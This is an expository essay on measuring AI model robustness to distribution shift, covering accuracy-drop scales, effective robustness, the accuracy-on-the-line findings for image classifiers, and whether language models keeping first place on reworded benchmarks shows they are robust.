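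A model that ranks first in every condition also ranks first on worst-condition accuracy, so this measure can never count against it, even though it seems a stricter test because it leaves out the model's good results. If model A ranks first everywhere, it beats model B even in the condition where A does worst. B's worst score is no higher than its score in that condition, so A's worst score must be higher than B's.

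Consistency is a measure of another kind, with individual answers as its target:

consistency = questions that receive the same answer in every condition / all questions

Consistency can be measured only when the conditions share the same questions, so it can't be measured on the newly written ones. It also can't be calculated from accuracy scores alone. Model A's accuracy fell from 92 to 84 per cent when the questions were reworded. At one extreme, 80 of its 1,000 answers could have changed from right to wrong while the rest stayed as they were, giving a consistency of 92 per cent. At the other, 160 right answers could have become wrong and all 80 wrong answers right, giving the same accuracy but a consistency of only 76 per cent.

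### Choosing a scale

B loses least on all four measures of change. C loses more than A as a proportion of its original score, but A loses more than C on the other three measures. Neither ordering of A and C is the correct one, because each measure suits a different use of the result.

A drop in percentage points measures how many more answers are wrong. In a thousand questions, A makes 200 more mistakes than expected from its original score, and C makes 180 more. This scale is the right one if every mistake matters equally, as is roughly true for a help desk that corrects them by hand. It is also the most familiar scale. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses it to compare models on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of that test. Most ImageNet models score about 12 points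 lower on ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, score about 6 points lower.

The proportional drop is the share of a model's right answers that it loses. It suits someone who is paid for each success and wants to know how much income is at risk. *COD10K-C* reports the complement, which is the share of clean performance that the model keeps. The proportional drop becomes misleading when accuracy is close to chance. A model that falls from 30 to 25 per cent on questions with four options has a proportional drop of only 16.7 per cent, even though it now does no better than guessing.

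Growth in error rate is a useful measure for a team that already has staff to catch a model's mistakes. The staff checking A would need to be 3.5 times as numerous, and those checking C 1.8 times. The measure penalises very accurate models heavily. A fall in accuracy from 99 to 98 per cent doubles the error rate, while a fall from 60 to 50 per cent multiplies it by only 1.25, even though the second fall adds ten times as many mistakes.

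Log-odds are useful for comparing models that start from different levels. Consider a question that a model answers correctly half the time and another that it gets right 92 per cent of the time. The same disturbance usually moves the first further, because the model's success rate on the second is already near its limit. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give the approximation for small changes:

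change in probability ≈ shift in log-odds × s × (1 − s)

Here *s* is the original chance of a right answer. The product s × (1 − s) is 0.25 at 50 per cent and about 0.07 at 92 per cent, so an equal shift in log-odds changes the chance more than three times as much at 50 per cent. When whole scores are converted to log-odds, A's loss looks much worse than B's. If B had fallen by 1.50, as A did, it would have dropped from 80 to about 47 per cent. If A had shifted only as much as B did, it would have scored about 87 per cent on the new questions instead of 72.

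Some evidence suggests that the log-odds scale fits how models behave. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that original and shifted accuracy follow a straight line on this scale across many image datasets and kinds of model. But the scale is a poor guide to how many staff to hire, because that depends on the number of mistakes, not the log-odds.

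Developers should choose a scale before they see the results and justify the choice by the model's intended use. Otherwise C's developers can quote percentage points to show that C is more robust than A, and A's developers can quote proportional drops to show the reverse. Publishing both accuracies does a lot to prevent this, because readers can then calculate any of the four measures.

All four also leave out how large the change in conditions was. A drop of 10 points after one misspelling is far worse than the same drop after fifty. *Control+Shift* (2024) measured how far altered image datasets lay from the training data and found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the distance. The rate of loss differed between models and was lower for those whose training had included altered copies of the images. When the size of a change is measurable, the loss per unit of change describes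 a model better than its loss in one condition.

### When every model loses the same amount

If every model in the invented table lost 30 points on a variant, A would fall from 92 to 62 per cent, B from 80 to 50 and C from 78 to 48. The order would not change, so Kendall's tau between the two conditions would be 1 and A would still rank first.

The order of the three models stayed the same after the change, so the ranking was robust. However, no model's accuracy was robust at any tolerance below 30 points. Writers typically observe that the order is stable and conclude that the model is robust.

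### A model that always gives the same answer

A model that replies "B" to every multiple-choice question is useless, but it has a consistency of 100 per cent. Its accuracy doesn't change when someone rewords the questions or adds typing errors, so its drop is zero on every scale.

Freiesleben and Grote address this by saying that analysing a model's robustness is meaningful only once the model performs well enough under its original conditions. That is sensible, but their formula doesn't include this requirement, so the useless model still satisfies the formula. In practice, a claim of robustness also needs a minimum level of accuracy. This applies to weak models in general, since a model that gets almost everything wrong can't get much worse.

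Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that demanding too much stability can force a model into this useless behaviour. Suppose that whenever a program for reading handwritten digits reads an image as a 2, it must also read every image within some fixed distance of it as a 2. Suppose also that a 2 can turn into a 3 through a chain of tiny changes, with a realistic image at every step. If the program reads the first image as a 2, it must read the next one as a 2, and so on until it reads the 3 as a 2. The only programs that meet the requirement are those that call every image a 2 and those that call none of them a 2.

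One solution is to let the distance shrink for images near the border between two digits. Hornischer thinks this makes the requirement too weak, because a typical neural network would then satisfy it however badly it was trained. He finds a version based on probabilities more promising. His proof matters less for reworded questions, because a chain of faithful paraphrases never leads to a question with a different answer. For images, though, it means that some answers near a border have to change, and a sensible tolerance allows for that.

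### When accuracy is stable and answers are not

Zhang and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, in which a model's accuracy stays the same while its answers change. They put meaningless text before test questions and checked the answers question by question. They made ten such texts, each containing about 21,000 characters of random strings three to eight letters long.

They tested eight language models on four sets of questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very difficult academic questions, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers. They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other sets. Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. They used the repeated answers to estimate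 the model's chance of answering that question correctly with and without the added text.

From these estimates they calculated two figures. Instability is the average size of the change in that chance, whether up or down:

instability = average over all questions of |chance with the text − chance without it|

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls. Both figures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect, because these models choose their words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues estimated this background by drawing repeated samples from the answers without the added text, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw instability was 4.6 points, of which 2.2 were background.

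The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures.

| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
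| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its accuracy didn't change, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. But its chance of a right answer changed by an average of 4.3 points per question, up or down, and fell by 19.7 points on the tenth of questions where it dropped most. Across the models, 88.3 per cent of the total change came from the tenth of questions that gained most and the tenth that lost most.

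The models were unstable on different questions, so a few badly written questions were not to blame. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Chance doesn't explain this lack of correlation, because when Zhang and colleagues randomly split each model's answers into halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Each model seems to be unstable on its own set of questions, which nobody could identify by reading the test.

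A model that keeps first place across conditions may be among the steadiest or among the least steady. In the published figures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked first on MMLU-Pro both with and without the meaningless text, but its instability was the second highest of the eight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first on GPQA in both conditions and had the smallest worst-tail degradation there.

A model can even lose rank while its score improves. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the GPQA science questions rose by 0.6 points with the added gibberish, but the model fell from second place to third because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points. By Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, Gemini's unexplained gain is as much a failure of stability as a loss of the same size would be.

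The size of these effects depends heavily on how the models were run. Zhang and colleagues switched off reasoning (the working-out a model does before it answers) or set it as low as possible. When they asked GPT-4.1 to work through MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning also reduced the effects in other models, but did not eliminate them. The effects should therefore be smaller than the table suggests when people use these models with reasoning switched on.

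In another respect, the instability figure is too low. It averages the ten texts before comparing them with the original, so if one text helps on a question and another hurts, the two effects cancel. Low figures can also make weak models look more robust than they are, as Zhang and colleagues warn. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 points, but the model answered 3.8 per cent of those questions correctly, so its score had little room to fall.

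The word "illusion" in the paper's title is too strong for some purposes. A company that marks thousands of documents and cares only about the total number of errors would have found GPT-4.1 perfectly robust to this text on MMLU-Pro, but a doctor who asks one question and gets an answer that depends on irrelevant notes higher up the page would not. The two users have different targets, so anyone who claims that a model is robust has to say which target they mean.

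### The score under hard conditions

Users, however, care about how well a model works in bad conditions, not how much its performance dropped. The help desk whose customers type in a hurry should still choose Model A, because Model B gives more wrong answers there even though its performance drops less.

The reply is correct, and it is a good argument for publishing scores under difficult conditions. But it supports the claim that A is the best of the three under these conditions, not that A is robust. The scores are enough to support that narrower claim, which is useful and often the one a buyer needs, so developers who mean it could state it without mentioning robustness.

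The drop matters when someone relies on a score from one condition in another, as the help desk manager did who expected accuracy to stay near 92 per cent. It matters even more if conditions may become worse than any tested. Suppose, as *Control+Shift* found for images, that accuracy falls in proportion to the size of the change, and count the distance from the original test to the newly written questions as 1. At distance *d*, A then scores 92 − 20*d* and B scores 80 − 10*d*. Both score 68 per cent when *d* is 1.2, and B leads by 65 to 62 when *d* is 1.5. Model A would have ranked first in every condition its developers tried but lost in one that was only slightly harder. Real models may not decline linearly, but the drops at least give some warning that B could overtake A, which the five first places do not.

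## Why the most accurate model usually leads on variants too

Model A lost far more accuracy than Model B on every variant and still ranked first on all of them, because it started 12 points ahead. Researchers have found that real image classifiers' accuracy on the original test closely predicts their accuracy on many variants, so the best model on the original usually ranks first or near the top on those variants too.

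### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been competing on two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about ten years. They tuned model after model against the same test images, so later models might have scored higher partly because they fitted quirks of those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set for each. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period, then paid workers to pick out the images that showed each class, as the original team had done. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet (ImageNetV2) and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

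Every model did worse on the new images, with scores falling by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these results for some of the ImageNet models show.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Original rank | New accuracy (%) | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 1 | 72.2 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 4 | 72.2 | 1 |
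| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 21 | 67.0 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 30 | 65.3 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 43 | 61.9 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 64 | 44.0 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 65 | 24.1 | 65 |

A straight line summarises the ImageNet results well, with both accuracies in per cent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For CIFAR-10 the line is 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7. Both slopes are above 1, so the more accurate models lost fewer points. This counts against the tuning explanation, under which the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, tuning could still have caused a drop of about the same size in every model.

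"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also concludes that robustness improves with accuracy, but that depends on whether robustness is measured by accuracy points lost or by growth in error rate. On a new CIFAR-10 test set, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, and that of one of the weakest fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The best model lost 2.9 points against the weaker model's 12.5, but its error rate rose by a factor of 2.8, against 1.9 for the weaker model.

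The most likely reason for the fall is that the new images were harder, although Recht and colleagues couldn't say in what way. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, selecting images by how often workers had picked them as examples of their class. The average score was 11.8 points below the original on the version with the least-picked images, 3.2 points below on the middle version and 2.1 points above on the version with the most-picked. All three had correct labels, and on each the models' new scores plotted against their original scores formed a straight line. But how often workers picked an image can't be the whole explanation, because they picked images in the original test 71 per cent of the time and those in the version with the 11.8-point drop 73 per cent of the time.

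*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) measures an image's difficulty by how easily a model confuses it with other classes, for instance when something other than a ship appears against the sea. The shifted test sets had higher average confusion scores than the original, and the paper identifies this as a major source of the drop in accuracy.

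### How widely the line holds

A rebuilt test is a mild variant, so the line might have appeared only on tests of that kind. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for it in many other settings, using more than 3,000 models. They trained each model on images from one source, tested it on unseen images from that source and on images from another, and plotted the second accuracy against the first. They put both accuracies on the probit scale, which stretches the two ends of the range much as log-odds do, because this brought the points closer to a straight line.

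The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in the second accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original test | Variant | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
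| Computer-drawn objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Pre-training here means earlier training on ImageNet. The wildlife models without it follow the line only loosely, but the other fits are close even though the kinds of change are very different.

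Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, the length of training and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, all of these changes moved models along the line. A developer who trains for longer or collects more data of the same kind can therefore expect both scores to rise by amounts the line predicts.

A high R² is weaker evidence than it seems about which model will rank first. The ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' study scored from 21 to 83 per cent on the original test, and a line can fit that range almost perfectly without predicting the order of models within half a point of each other. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original images, but NASNet finished two places above it on the new ones.

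### Explanations for the line

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which such a line could arise, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, the accuracy of a model comes out as:

probit(accuracy) = (skill − average difficulty) / √(variance of difficulty + 1)

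A variant may change the mean and variance of difficulty, but by the same amount for every model. On the probit scale, a model's accuracy on each test is then a linear function of its skill, so its accuracy on one test is also a linear function of its accuracy on the other. The most skilled model ranks first on both tests, however hard either is.

If this account is right, models differ in robustness only because they differ in skill, so ranking first on a variant shows nothing that the original test hadn't already shown. The account also implies that a variant makes the same questions harder for every model. But when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang disturbed language models with meaningless text, different models were unstable on different questions.

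Miller and colleagues instead treat two classes of image as two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a model as a flat boundary between them. A variant changes how far apart the clouds are and how spread out they are, and shifts them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, the random shift has almost no effect on any particular boundary. The change in distance and spread affects every model in the same proportion, which produces a line.

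This second account has the advantage of predicting where the line should fail. It should fail when a variant changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, but 0.44 with ordinary noise, which has no such pattern. The line should also fail if someone who knows the models' weaknesses chooses the shift, or if some models were pre-trained on data that contain information about the shift.

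Miller and colleagues also cite an explanation by Mania and Sra, which is based on how similar the models are. Roughly, a line appears if certain combinations of errors by several models are about as likely on the variant as on the original. The three explanations are compatible, and in each the line appears because the variant affects the models in much the same way.

### What first place on a variant adds

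Suppose evaluators have tested a large group of ordinary models on both the original test and the new questions in the invented example. The results lie along this line, in which logit means log-odds:

logit(new) = 0.6 × logit(original) − 0.31

An ordinary model that scores 92 per cent on the original test should then score 76.0 on the new questions, and one that scores 80 should score 62.8. From the original scores alone, we would expect A to beat B by about 13 points on the new questions. A beat B by only 2. We learn little from its first place, because A could have fallen 13 points short of its expected score and still beaten an ordinary model of B's level.

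The image models behind these findings date from 2021 or earlier, but some researchers now assume the same tendency in language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether doing well on one out-of-distribution test goes with doing well on another. A plain correlation would mostly reflect that a model with better in-domain scores also tends to do better elsewhere. The paper therefore measures a model at several points during training, removes the part of each out-of-distribution score that the in-domain score predicts, and correlates what is left.

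First place on a variant is more informative when the leading models were nearly tied on the original test. Their original scores can't predict which of them will lead on the variant, so the result there is new information, although it may only reflect chance. New questions can also expose a model that memorised the old ones, because its score on the new ones should fall well below what its original score predicts.

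### Effective robustness

The line supplies the expected score needed to calculate effective robustness, the measure proposed in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*:

effective robustness = accuracy on the variant − accuracy expected from the original score

The expected accuracy comes from a line through baseline models, which in that study were 78 ImageNet models with standard training. Model A's 92 per cent is ln(0.92 / 0.08) = 2.44 in log-odds. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.31 gives 1.16, and converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.16), or about 0.76. Model A scored 72 per cent on the new questions, so its effective robustness is −4.0 points.

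| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 92 | 80 | 78 |
| Expected on the new questions | 76.0 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| Actual on the new questions | 72 | 70 | 60 |
| Effective robustness | −4.0 | +7.2 | −1.0 |

The model that ranks first in all five conditions does worse on the new questions than expected from the line, while B, which never ranks first, does much better than expected. B and C started almost level, but B lost 10 points and C lost 18. An ordinary model at their level loses about 17 points, so B's loss is unusually small, while C's is typical.

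Real models seldom stand out as much as B does. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with some feature meant to make them robust. On rebuilt test sets and other collections of unaltered photographs, most of these features added little or no effective robustness. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a model trained on 11,000 image classes and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram pictures, but −0.23 for one trained on 300 million images.

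Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose each question has four options, and A's developers make it guess at random on half the questions. Its accuracy falls to 58.5 per cent on the original test and 48.5 per cent on the new questions. The line predicts 47.4 per cent on the new questions for a model with that original accuracy, so A's effective robustness rises from −4.0 to +1.1. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model with random guesses has this effect.

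*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* guards against this with a second figure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the variant that a modification causes. For A's guessing it is −23.5 points. The same pattern occurs in practice on a test that uses neighbouring video frames, where models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. On average, they were more accurate on the variant than their original accuracy predicted, but less accurate on it than comparable models without the special training.

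The result also depends on the baseline models. If the evaluators had used a group whose accuracy fell more on the new questions, and the line had −0.60 instead of −0.31, A's expected score would be 70.4 and its effective robustness +1.6. Another difficulty is that a model that ranks first may be more accurate than every baseline model, in which case its expected score comes from extending the line beyond the data.

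### The choice of original test

CLIP models can sort photographs into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet, which is known as zero-shot use. Several studies reported that zero-shot CLIP models have exceptional effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows that this result depends on which test is treated as the original.

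It compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The CLIP models were generally above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the original test, so they seemed more robust. When the original test was drawn from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the CLIP models' line. Each group looked robust when the original test was unlike its training data, because a model scores low for its ability on such a test. The line then predicts a low score on the variant too, and the model beats that prediction.

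The paper solves this by predicting accuracy on the variant from two original tests, one matching each group's training data, which means fitting a plane instead of a line. With ImageNet as the only original test, effective robustness over four variants averaged 2.59 points for the YFCC models and 5.96 for CLIP models trained on LAION, another captioned collection. With two original tests, the averages were 0.77 and 0.00.

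The plane also predicts much better than the line. In the comparison with LAION, R² on a variant made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Adding a second predictor always improves the fit a little, but not by that much. The paper also checked some ready-made LAION models that were not used in the fitting, and their average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. It was still 7.49 points on the renditions, and slightly negative on two of the other variants.

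So CLIP's training data account for most of its apparent gain. Whether that matters depends on the reader's purpose. A researcher who wants to know if CLIP's training method makes models robust needs the second original test. A buyer comparing two models with equal ImageNet scores may only care that one does better on sketches, whatever the reason.

The correction is also hard to apply to many current models because it requires knowing what data they were trained on, which developers often keep private. In the invented example, B's +7.2 may reflect real robustness, or B may have trained on material unlike the original test, so that its score of 80 understates its ability.

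### Where the line weakens or reverses

Effective robustness has no meaning if accuracy on the original test doesn't predict accuracy on the variant. Miller and colleagues found this in Camelyon17, a test of detecting tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, which prepare and photograph their slides differently. Among models that scored 95 per cent on slides from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Because accuracy at the original hospitals doesn't predict accuracy at the new one, first place there would be much more informative than first place on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

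The way researchers build a variant can also distort the line. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A model with a large lead on ImageNet-A may therefore be only somewhat better than ResNet-50.

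Sometimes the line slopes downwards, so that the models with the best original scores do worst on the variant. Earlier experiments by Teney and others (2022), cited in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), suggested that the upward line holds for most datasets but not all. Sanyal and colleagues find that the line can reverse when the training data contain wrong labels, the model memorises them, and the images have many features that are irrelevant to the task or only misleadingly linked to the label.

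Researchers trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the label, then tested them on a standard set of satellite images without this clue. When the training labels were correct, models that were more accurate on images with the clue were also more accurate on images without it. The relation reversed when the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they reproduced every label, right or wrong. Among models that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels, the two accuracies again rose together, though the relation was weaker.

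To memorise a wrong label, a model has to give weight to features of the image other than the object it shows. This may do little harm on the original test, but if a variant changes many of those features at once, their small effects can add up to a wrong answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear models. In their simulations, more training data made the problem worse, because the same rate of mislabelling then produces more wrong labels to memorise.

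A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relation between original and variant scores stayed positive at low noise rates and reversed only at higher ones, so ordinary mislabelling needn't change which model leads. But developers who take labels from the web and train a model until it reproduces all of them have less reason to trust that the model with the best original score will also lead on the variants.

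### Whether these benchmarks test robustness

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and may learn to tell them apart by the background. This shortcut fails only when cows appear on sand, so a model that relies on it can rank first on both the original test and a variant in which the cows still stand on grass.

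Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks meant to detect shortcuts don't change those shortcuts enough to matter. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable variant must reverse the misleading link between the shortcut and the correct answer, or weaken it sufficiently. Both papers find that, on tests that meet their conditions, models' accuracy on the original data should not have a strong positive correlation with their accuracy on the variant. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues report that most leading benchmarks do show this correlation, so ranking first on them is poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

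An upward line can also hide failures within a single variant. Suppose a common shortcut fails on 300 of the 1,000 newly written questions. Model A might answer 90 of these 300 correctly and 630 of the other 700, for a total of 720. Model B might answer 150 of the 300 and 550 of the 700, for a total of 700. A ranks first by 2 percentage points overall but trails by 20 on the questions where the shortcut fails.

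Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of a variant's images on which higher original accuracy predicted lower accuracy. They found some, occasionally containing more than half of the variant's images. Such a search is likely to find some images on which weaker models do better by chance, so the subsets matter only if their images have something in common. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the subsets as semantically coherent. If that is right, someone who works mainly with such images could do worse by choosing the top-ranked model.

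Miller and colleagues draw the opposite practical lesson where the upward line holds: people can choose the model with the best original score. The two positions are compatible because they concern different changes. The advice works for satellite photographs taken a few years later, where original accuracy closely predicted the results. At Camelyon17's new hospital, it could have selected a model that did no better than chance.

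## What a language model shows by keeping its rank on reworded tests

If a model stays first on reworded questions, this is evidence of robustness only so far as a fragile model with the same original score would probably have lost its place. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of staying first if robust / chance of staying first if fragile

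A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the model is robust where they were, and a ratio of 8 multiplies them by eight.

### A worked example

Suppose that when a test is reworded, robust models lose 3 percentage points on average and fragile models lose 10. Losses within each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points for robust models and 4 for fragile ones. Model B in the invented table loses 3 points, from 80 to 77. Model A starts 12 points ahead of B, so it stays first unless it loses more than 15. Robust models almost never lose that much, and only about 11 per cent of fragile models do. The likelihood ratio for A staying first is therefore 1.00 / 0.89, or about 1.1. If A was thought equally likely to be robust or fragile before the test, staying first raises the chance that it is robust from 50 to 53 per cent.

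The table adds two cases in which A starts only 2 points ahead of B.

| A's original score | B's loss | A stays first if it loses less than | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 3 points | 15 points | 100% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 82 | 3 points | 5 points | 84% | 11% | 8.0 |
| 82 | 10 points | 12 points | 100% | 69% | 1.4 |

If A has a small lead over B and B's score holds steady, staying first is good evidence and would raise the chance that A is robust from 50 to 89 per cent. But if B also loses 10 points, a fragile A will usually stay ahead of it, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4.

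Ranking first in more conditions adds little evidence when each first place has a low ratio. Even if A's four altered conditions counted as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 1.1, their combined ratio would be only about 1.5.

A's drop in score is much stronger evidence about its robustness than its rank is. A scored 8 points lower on the reworded questions, and under these assumptions a drop of that size is about ten times as likely for a fragile model as for a robust one. This lowers the chance that A is robust from 50 to 9 per cent. If A's developers publish only its rank, they report weak evidence that it is robust and leave out strong evidence that it is fragile.

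### Studies in which the order mostly holds

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions, and the models kept nearly the same order. They drew 1,000 versions of each benchmark, each with one randomly chosen wording of every question, and took each model's median score. Kendall's tau between the original order and the order by median score was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But on MMLU, 28 models scored worse than on the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored better. On 15 to 30 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark, the average model gave at least two different answers across the six wordings.

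Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks compare models reasonably well but overstate how good the models are. That seems right for the order as a whole, but a high tau is little evidence that first place is stable. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and tau can exceed 0.9 with as many as 28 of them reversed. The four best models on MMLU all scored 80 or 81 per cent, so any of them could have come first on the paraphrases without much effect on tau. Using medians also favours stability. Each of the 1,000 versions mixes six wordings, so a model's bad luck with one phrasing tends to cancel its good luck with another.

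*Same Meaning, Different Scores* tests changes of vocabulary and sentence structure separately. A language model replaced words with synonyms to change the vocabulary, and rearranged sentences, for instance from active to passive, to change the structure. The study ran 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In AMEGA, it writes free-form answers about 20 medical cases, which another model marks against clinical guidelines. The table gives losses in percentage points, except for AMEGA, where they are in points out of 50.

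| Benchmark | Questions | Tau, synonyms | Average loss, synonyms | Tau, rearranged sentences | Average loss, rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 0.98 | 7.72 | 0.99 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 0.93 | 3.38 | 0.87 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Substituting synonyms on MMLU caused by far the largest drop in scores, in percentage points, but barely changed the models' ranking. Someone who judged robustness by how little the ranking changed would have considered this one of the mildest changes in the study.

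GPT-OSS-120b, the MMLU leader, is a real example of the pattern in the invented table. It scored 86.1 per cent on the original questions and lost 9.7 points when words were replaced with synonyms, the joint second-largest loss among the 23 models. It still ranked first, at 76.4 per cent, because its closest rivals lost about 9 points each and ended at 76.1. When the sentences were rearranged, it lost 2.4 points and stayed first by 0.1, although no model lost more. Its rivals' scores also fell, as in the third row of the likelihood table.

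Replacing words with synonyms probably lowers scores partly because it damages the questions. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option was "Hierarchy of needs", but the altered version reads "Ladder of necessities". The question tests the name of Maslow's theory, so a well-read student might fairly object to the change. Models that fail such questions may be less fragile than they appear from their scores.

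### Studies in which the order changes

*Brittlebench*, by contrast, applied 15 alterations to six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in 63 per cent of cases. The alterations include typing errors, paraphrases and padding, which adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt. The idea of padding came from reWordBench, a 2025 test of reward models, which score other models' answers.

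The 63 per cent counts any change in the order, including a swap between fifth and sixth place. First place was much more stable. On scores averaged over the six benchmarks, the largest Qwen model, Qwen-32b, led on the unaltered questions and stayed first under 14 of the 15 alterations. Typing errors lowered its score by 7.5 points, but it still ranked first. The exception was padding with spaces, which lowered its score to 76.1 per cent, below the 78.5 per cent scored by a smaller model, Qwen-8b.

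The models were also tested with a few solved examples in the prompt. Qwen-32b's lead was only 1.2 points, but it again stayed first under 14 of the 15 alterations. The exception was typing errors, which lowered its score by 18.3 points and dropped it to fourth place. Its original lead was too small to offset that loss, so its rank reflected a weakness that was only partly visible in the test without examples.

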